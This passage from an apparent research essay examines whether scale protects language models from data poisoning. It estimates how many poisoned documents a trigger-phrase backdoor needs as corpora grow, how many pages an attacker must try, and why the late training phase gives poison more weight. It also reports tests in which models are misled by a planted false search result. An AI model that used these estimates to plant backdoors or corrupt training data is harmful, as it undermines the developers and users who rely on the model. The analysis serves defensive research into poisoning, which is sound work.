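The largest test with a fixed number of poisoned documents used 260 billion tokens, and recent open models train on far more. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, for example, trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

Beam and both DeepSeek models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the table gives tokens per parameter in two ways.

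| Model | Training tokens | Multiple of 260 billion | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the 250-document test | 260 billion | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 23 | 850 | 850 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 10.5 trillion | 40 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Beam | 23.8 trillion | 92 | 47 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 123 | 113 | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 127 | 21 | 670 |

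The largest corpus tested is less than a hundredth the size of the largest one discussed here. The gap in tokens per parameter worries me more, because any dilution effect that the experiments missed would show up there. Souly and colleagues trained models on at most twice the compute-optimal amount of data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) says that developers often train on ten times the compute-optimal amount or more, and the 8-billion-parameter LLM-jp-4 model was trained on 66 times that amount.

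Suppose that 250 documents are enough for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the compute-optimal 160 billion tokens, and that the corpus then grows to 10.5 trillion tokens while the model stays the same size. With b = 0 in the formula above, the attacker still needs 250 documents. With b = 0.3 the attacker would need about 880, and with b = 0.5 about 2,000. The runs on half and double corpora could have missed an effect as large as b = 0.5. Writing 2,000 documents is easy, but at Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, getting them into the corpus would take about 1.5 million attempts on random pages.

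Current training also differs from the experiments in ways that could help either side.

Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones, so each text was used 1.73 times on average. If a repeated document counts as much as a new one, an attacker would need only about 145 documents for 250 exposures. But developers tend to repeat the text they rate highest, which may not include an attacker's page.

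Training batches are larger too. Pythia was trained on batches of about 2.1 million tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on batches of up to 94.4 million. One poisoned document of 1,680 tokens makes up 0.08% of a Pythia batch but only 0.0018% of the largest DeepSeek batch, so it has much less weight in the update. Nobody seems to have tested whether this weakens a backdoor. If it does, large developers may already have some unplanned protection.

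Many developers now finish pretraining with a phase of selected text. *Olmo 3* describes one of 100 billion tokens, including machine-written mathematics, reasoning and instructions. Poison from the main phase is therefore followed by a long period of mostly unrelated training. Souly and colleagues tracked three language-switch backdoors through clean training and saw them fade at different speeds, for no clear reason. Their charts run to about 3,000 steps, or some 6 billion tokens, which is about 6% of Olmo 3's late phase. If the same 250 documents got into the selected text instead, their share of that phase would be about 59 times their share of the main one, and little training would follow to weaken their effect.

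Machine-written text enlarges a corpus without adding pages that outsiders can edit. But a model that writes it from web pages may repeat their false claims, as the rewriting test showed. DeepSeek's developers filter out web text that looks mass-produced or templated, to keep models from degrading on machine-written text. The filter could also remove an attacker's comments if they posted thousands of similar ones.

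### Whether more capable models judge sources better

When a system searches before it answers, the model reads any poisoned text alongside clean sources, and a more capable model might recognize the poisoned text as unreliable. Tests from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built small artificial webs with 15,476 articles in total and asked questions that models couldn't answer from memory. They put one false article at the top of the first search results. The models could run any number of searches and read any number of articles.

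| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 14% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 22% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 28% |

The better models kept somewhat more of their accuracy, but all of them did badly. GPT-5 made 6.6 tool calls per question with the false article and 6.5 without it, so it hardly searched more when sources disagreed. People using the same search tool got 93% right with the false article and 98% without it, in a small sample from one of the artificial webs. The questions were therefore answerable, and the models failed at comparing the sources.

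Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested newer models in *What Counts as Evidence?*, using short invented scenarios in which two sources disagree. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which claim it supported. Then they swapped the records and measured how much each model's choices changed.

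| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% | 0.3 |

More capable models seem better at recognising the better source, since the smallest Qwen models failed at it and nearly all the large models managed it. But greater capability doesn't seem to make models act on that information. Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the source with the better record, yet its choices didn't change at all when the records were switched.

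A low number in the last column isn't always a fault. Track records had little effect on GPT-5.4's choices, but whether two reports came from separate observations changed them by 70 points. That sensitivity could protect it against an attacker who publishes the same claim on several pages. In Chen, Ren and colleagues' tests of false search results, the small GPT-5.4-mini resisted three false pages far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

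Instructions can change the habit without a larger model. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts for Qwen3.5-27B, organised them by source and added a rule for weighing evidence, the effect of the swap rose from 1 point to 64. In the 9-billion-parameter version it stayed below 1 point, although the added rule made that model respond more to whether reports came from separate observations. So using track records may take some capability, but developers also have to train or instruct a model to do it. The scenarios were also easier than the web in one respect, because they stated each source's track record, which a typical web page doesn't.

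### What a claim about scale has to specify

The claim that larger models are safer from poisoning is too vague to test unless it specifies the attacker's aim, the route of attack, and whether the corpus, the model, or both are growing. A corpus that dilutes general damage may do nothing against a trigger, and a bigger corpus can't correct a false page that a model reads while answering.

Whether larger corpora and larger models are safer can depend on whether poison is measured in documents that reach the corpus or in pages the attacker tries to poison. For the gibberish attack, getting 250 documents into the corpus might take attempts on 190,000 pages or on only 350, depending on how well the attacker chooses them. A stricter filter raises the number of pages the attacker must try but not the number of documents needed, so it makes the attack harder only when poison is measured in pages.

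Whether a larger corpus is safer also depends on the defence, which may be nothing more than ordinary training. A larger training set strengthens Levine and Feizi's voting scheme, but that doesn't help a developer who trains a single model in the usual way.

If an attacker adds a fixed number of poisoned tokens to the pretraining text to make a model worse in general, the damage probably shrinks as the developer adds clean text, even with ordinary training. But when the attacker's aim is to make the model produce gibberish after a rare phrase, adding clean text did not weaken the attack at any corpus size that Souly and colleagues tested.
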